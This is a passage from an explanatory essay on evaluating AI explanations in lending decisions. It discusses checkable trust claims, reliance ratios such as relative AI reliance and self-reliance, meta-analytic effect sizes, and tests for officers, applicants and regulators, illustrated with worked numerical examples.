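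Defenders of social explanations can reply that technical ones have the same problem. The percentages in the advert experiment were made up, just as the certificate was, and they produced the highest trust among people who considered themselves highly skilled. A social claim may even be easier to check, because someone can ask the supposed issuer whether a certificate exists, while checking the percentages would require access to the model.

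This reply works only if somebody does check and false claims have consequences. Suppose that 50 of 100 lenders have sound formulas, and that an auditor passes 45 of the sound ones and 5 of the others. If false claims are punished and only lenders that pass call themselves certified, 45 of the 50 certified lenders, or 90%, have sound formulas. If nobody punishes false claims and all 100 lenders call themselves certified, the figure is 50%, and the applicant learns nothing from the same sentence on the letter.

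Every social claim should therefore be checkable by a person or body, not necessarily the applicant, that can act on the result. The table shows how the lender could rewrite some typical claims to meet this condition, assuming the new versions are true.

| Empty claim | Checkable claim | Who can check it and act |
|---|---|---|
| "Our system is certified." | "An independent auditor, named below, tested our current formula in May for accuracy and discrimination." | The auditor, who can withdraw its approval |
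| "Experts designed our formula." | "Our credit team built the formula from loans we made between 2018 and 2022. Our head of lending is responsible for it." | The regulator, which can inspect the records and question the head of lending |
| "We treat everyone fairly." | "Each year we publish refusal and repayment rates for parents returning to work and for other applicants." | Campaign groups, which can complain to the regulator or support a legal challenge |
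| "We value your feedback." | "A member of staff who can overturn this decision will reply within 14 days." | The applicant, who can take a complaint to an ombudsman |

A claim also has to address what the recipient is worried about. The line about the Information Commissioner's Office didn't specify what the regulator had certified. A certificate for data security would not be evidence that a formula predicts repayment, and a certificate for last year's formula may not apply to this year's.

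Even a checkable claim can go unchecked, as happened with Zholia Alemi's supposed medical qualifications, so it helps to tell people what checks have led to. Knowles and Richards recommend publicising cases in which someone found a harmful system and withdrew it, because this shows that the rules are enforced. The lender could write, "Last year's audit found that we were wrongly refusing some self-employed people, so we changed the formula and invited them to apply again." Some readers may trust the lender less after learning about the mistake, but they will have better evidence that somebody looks for mistakes and the lender corrects them.

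## Testing whether the explanation worked

A lender that tells applicants about a mistake its auditor found may get lower trust ratings. If it uses those ratings to judge its explanation letters, it will cut the sentence about the mistake and keep the ones that only sound reassuring. It therefore needs tests that an explanation would fail if it gave applicants no real information.

The right test depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation for a loan officer works if the officer follows the score when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. An explanation for an applicant works if the applicant can spot a mistake, object to it and choose a sensible next step. Both need to understand something about the decision to do this, but neither has to trust the lender more.

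### What a trust score leaves out

Questionnaires measure people's attitudes rather than their behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how researchers measure appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured this through behaviour. Twenty of the 22 also used questionnaires about things such as trust, confidence and mental effort. They conclude that these ratings don't show whether reliance is appropriate, partly because people may report high trust in a system just for agreeing with them.

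Attitudes and behaviour are only loosely related, as in the fact-checking experiment that Sun reprints. Ratings can also reflect the wrong things. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case where a tool's interface could make doctors more confident in it without making them significantly more accurate.

Some trust ratings don't measure trust, because the participants have nothing to lose or already know the answer. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven datasets that researchers use to test explanations of language systems. They considered how much work each task takes and whether a wrong answer could do harm, and judged at most three datasets suitable for studying trust. A lender will learn little from asking passers-by whether they trust a sample score, because the passers-by have no loan at stake.

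Questionnaires are useful for finding out what people feel, such as whether applicants would be afraid to complain, but less useful for measuring understanding, since people often think they understand more than they do. A better test of understanding is to ask them to predict what the system will do in a new case, an ability researchers call simulatability. An officer should also have to predict where the formula will go wrong, because someone can forecast every score perfectly and still not know which ones to ignore.

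### Two ratios that separate good reliance from bad

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance by having people decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. They count only cases where the person's first decision differs from the AI's advice, because when the two match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

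They then calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all those where the person began wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all those where the person began right and the AI was wrong.

Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose an officer looks at 100 old loans and judges whether each borrower repaid. The officer and the formula are both right on 50 loans, only the formula is right on 30, only the officer is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. The table shows how many of the officer's final answers are correct without an explanation and with each of two explanations, assuming the officer never changes an answer the formula agrees with.

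| | Cases | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the formula right | 30 | 24 | 27 | 27 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Final accuracy** | | **78%** | **78%** | **84%** |
| Relative AI reliance | | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Relative self-reliance | | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With explanation A, the officer adopts the formula's answer in 36 of the 40 disagreements, up from 30 without an explanation. Accuracy stays at 78% because three of the six extra adoptions are right and three are wrong. A lender that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation did nothing.

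The officer has also become worse at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the formula and had no explanation, they accepted 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With explanation A, they accept 90% of both. Explanation B is better because the officer again adopts the formula's answer in 30 disagreements, but the formula is right in more of them.

The formula alone would get 80 of the 100 loans right. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Only explanation B meets that standard.

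The same example shows why a lender should ask how any figure for "overreliance" was calculated. Without an explanation, the officer wrongly switches to the formula's answer in 6 cases. Srinivasan and Thomason divide by the disagreements in which the formula was wrong, here 10, which gives 60%. Raees and Papangelis, in their list of formulas, divide by all disagreements, here 40, which gives 15%. If we also count the 10 cases that both got wrong from the start, the officer ends up sharing 16 of the formula's 20 wrong answers, or 80%.

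### What the ratios have shown

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily have been chance. Average trust was almost the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

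Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply following the AI more often, because relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. This is too confident, because the experiment could have missed a modest fall. Each participant judged 16 reviews, and each ratio depended on only about four of them. Neither group was significantly more accurate with the AI's help than without it.

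Other kinds of explanation may shift the balance more. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than those based only on features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Both differences could be anywhere from about 1 percentage point or less to more than 20. The conversational interfaces that He and colleagues tested had a similar drawback, since people who used them gave up correct answers more often.

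A recent experiment comes close to the pattern of explanation A. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. Participants saw each advert with a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, which was correct for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. Some received written explanations, with or without the separate verdicts.

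| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |

The separate verdicts made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The effect appeared when the two verdicts agreed, as if people took agreement as proof, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Written explanations increased the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, mainly by making people accept more correct advice. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that people had become better at recognising wrong advice.

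Accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that accuracy can rise this way even if people can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right about 70% of yes/no cases. Someone who follows half its advice at random will be right 50% of the time. Someone who follows 90% at random will be right 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66% of the time. An explanation that moved people from following 50% of the advice to following 90% would look successful, but people would do better by accepting all of it, which would make them right 70% of the time. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in all four groups, well below the AI's 75%.

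Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that many real decisions don't require people to give an answer before seeing the advice, and that people may cling to their first answer once they have given it. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the advice from the start, but that left them unable to tell what participants would have decided alone, so their figures are not the same measure as Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. A lender could ask officers for a first answer on a random sample of files and compare their final decisions with those on the other files.

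### How much explanations improve decisions overall

Atf and Lewis pooled studies of explainability and trust and found a correlation of about 0.2 between the two. A newer meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers performance instead. It combines 33 studies from 27 articles, all experiments in which people made decisions that were either correct or incorrect. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much performance varies from person to person.

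| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation, compared with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation, compared with AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| *The second comparison, by risk of bias* | | |
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| *The second comparison, by type of explanation* | | |
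| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The first row combines the benefit of the explanation with that of the AI's prediction, so a company selling explanations could mislead buyers by quoting 0.52. The second row isolates the explanation's effect, which is tiny. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, one standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points of accuracy, so an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred, and 0.52 about six.

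Even 0.09 may overestimate the effect. Studies found larger benefits when they were at greater risk of bias, for example because of how they assigned people to groups or reported their results. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The types of explanation didn't differ significantly. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type, which could also explain why results vary between studies. The result for counterfactuals is weak evidence about their value to applicants, because the experiments tested whether people classified cases correctly, while a refused applicant uses a counterfactual to decide what to do next.

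Haag's meta-analysis measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people judged better or just agreed more often with an AI that is usually right. Haag also excluded studies in which people received explanations only after finishing a task, so the results don't show whether explanations help officers learn over time.

### Damaging the system to see whether trust falls

The ratios show whether people act well on advice, but not whether their trust depends on the quality of the system. Jacovi and colleagues propose a direct test of this, based on their definition of warranted trust:

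1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by damaging it, improving it, or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more trust follows the change, the more of it is warranted. To test an explanation this way, the lender could give some officers the sound formula and others a damaged one that looks the same on screen. Within each group, some officers would see no explanation, some a reassuring one and some an informative one. Suppose they rated their trust out of 10 as follows:

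| | Sound formula | Damaged formula | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Reassuring explanation | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Informative explanation | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The last column shows that only the informative explanation helps officers tell the two formulas apart. A lender that looked only at the average would mistakenly choose the reassuring explanation instead.

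The lender might damage the formula by making each year in the job count for 4 points instead of 1. Someone with an income of £10,000 and two years in the job would then score 2 + 8 = 10 and pass. An officer who sees only the 10 has no reason to object, but one who sees the calculation can tell that something is wrong.

The damage must affect the quality people are supposed to trust. A formula with a hidden penalty for certain postcodes might predict repayment as well as before, so it would test trust in the lender's fairness, not its accuracy. The two versions should also run at the same speed and look equally polished, or trust may fall for an irrelevant reason. The lender should use old applications, tell the officers afterwards what it did, and never send a damaged score to a real applicant.

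If trust doesn't fall, the explanation may be hiding the fault, or the officers may not have had enough evidence to notice it. The lender can find out which by also showing some officers the loans' outcomes. If only those officers lose trust, the fault was noticeable, but the explanation didn't reveal it.

### What these measures miss on a social account

All these tests are for users who can choose whether to follow a system's advice. An applicant receives the lender's decision and has no advice to accept or reject, so the two ratios don't apply. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have paid little attention to people's ability to contest AI outputs, or to how reliance develops over time. Most of the studies they reviewed measured one-off interactions, and 20 of the 22 recruited people without special expertise.

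If trust comes from dealings with people and institutions, a single test session will miss most of it. An applicant's view of the lender may depend on what happens after a complaint, which could take months. The lender could survey the same applicants when they apply, after the decision, and six months later, and record what its staff did in between. If trust fell among applicants whose complaints it ignored and recovered among those whose cases it corrected, that would be some evidence that trust depended on the lender's conduct.

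The damage test also needs adapting for applicants who trust the lender because of an independent audit. They won't notice when someone damages the formula, so their trust won't change that day. Their trust may still be warranted if the auditor would catch the fault and the public would hear about it. The lender could give the auditor a faulty formula without warning and check whether the auditor withdraws approval. Separately, it could show volunteers a letter reporting a withdrawal and check whether their trust falls. If either check failed, it would mean that applicants' trust doesn't depend on the quality of the formula.

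Some of the people affected never see the system or the explanation. Self-employed people who hear that a lender refuses applicants like them may not apply. If five of the lender's customers rate their trust at 8 and five rate it at 2, the average is 5. If the five distrustful customers then leave, the average rises to 8, although nobody's trust has increased. The lender should therefore survey people who considered applying and didn't, as well as its customers.

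Finally, with a trust score, all distrust counts as failure, even when the lender deserves to be distrusted. Anyone who reports a trust score should also report independent evidence of the lender's quality, because the score can't show whether high or low trust is the better result.

### Testing with the officer

The lender should test its explanations on its own officers, using old files with known outcomes. It should randomly choose which officers see the explanation, ask every officer for a decision before and after seeing the score, and calculate both ratios. It should also compare the officers' accuracy with that of the formula alone. If officers with the explanation accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, the lender should change the explanation even if total accuracy has gone up.

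Relative self-reliance is imprecise when few files contribute to it. In the 100-loan example, only 10 do, so a single decision changes it by 0.1. The lender can include more files that the formula got wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews, where the AI was wrong half the time. But officers who notice so many errors may sensibly start to ignore the formula. Testing more officers on a realistic mix of files avoids this problem, though it costs more.

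Old files will also say little about applicants the lender has always refused, because it has no repayment records for them.

### Testing with the applicant

A test of explanations for applicants should include some decisions that deserve a challenge and some that don't. The lender could give 200 volunteers the details of an imaginary applicant and a refusal letter, with the wrong income in half the letters. It would then ask the volunteers whether they would object to the refusal, and why.

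Suppose 100 people receive a letter containing the mistake and another 100 receive a correct one. With the current letter, 30 people in the first group and 25 in the second object. A friendlier letter that invites complaints raises these numbers to 60 and 55, so it encourages people to complain without helping them recognise when they should. A letter that lists the recorded facts and leads to 75 and 10 objections is much better. Some people who object to a correct letter may reasonably think the rule itself is unfair, so the lender should read their reasons and count those objections separately.

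To test whether people can act on a letter, the lender could ask them to choose between several plans, such as moving to a job that pays £35,000 or staying another year on the same pay. It could then randomly send real applicants either the old letter or the new one and compare what happens to the two groups, as long as both letters meet its legal duties.

A lender comparing a new rejection letter with the old one should count everyone who received each letter, including those who never applied again. Suppose 1,000 people receive the old letter, 100 reapply and 60 succeed. Another 1,000 receive the new letter, 300 reapply and 150 succeed. The success rate among those who reapplied fell from 60% to 50%, but 90 more people got a loan. Some of those who didn't get a loan from this lender may have borrowed elsewhere or wisely decided not to borrow, so the lender should ask them before counting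 their cases as failures of the letter.

A low number of appeals can mean that decisions are sound or that applicants can't tell when a decision is wrong. To find out which, the lender could have someone independent recheck a random 100 of every 1,000 refusals. If 5 of the 100 are mistaken, there are probably about 50 mistakes in the 1,000. If only 10 applicants have won an appeal, about 40 others were wrongly refused a loan, and the letters and complaints process didn't help them correct the error.

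### Testing with the regulator

For a regulator, the lender's documents work if an inspector can use them to find faults. The regulator could commission several sets of documents for imaginary lenders, some with a planted problem such as a postcode penalty or test results from an outdated formula. Inspectors who didn't know which sets were faulty would look for problems. The regulator would count the faults they found, the false alarms they raised and the hours they took, and change its documentation rules if inspectors often missed important faults.

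It could also require lenders to state, before a test, which measure they will use and what result would make them withdraw an explanation. A lender that can choose among trust, agreement and accuracy after the test will usually find at least one that improved.
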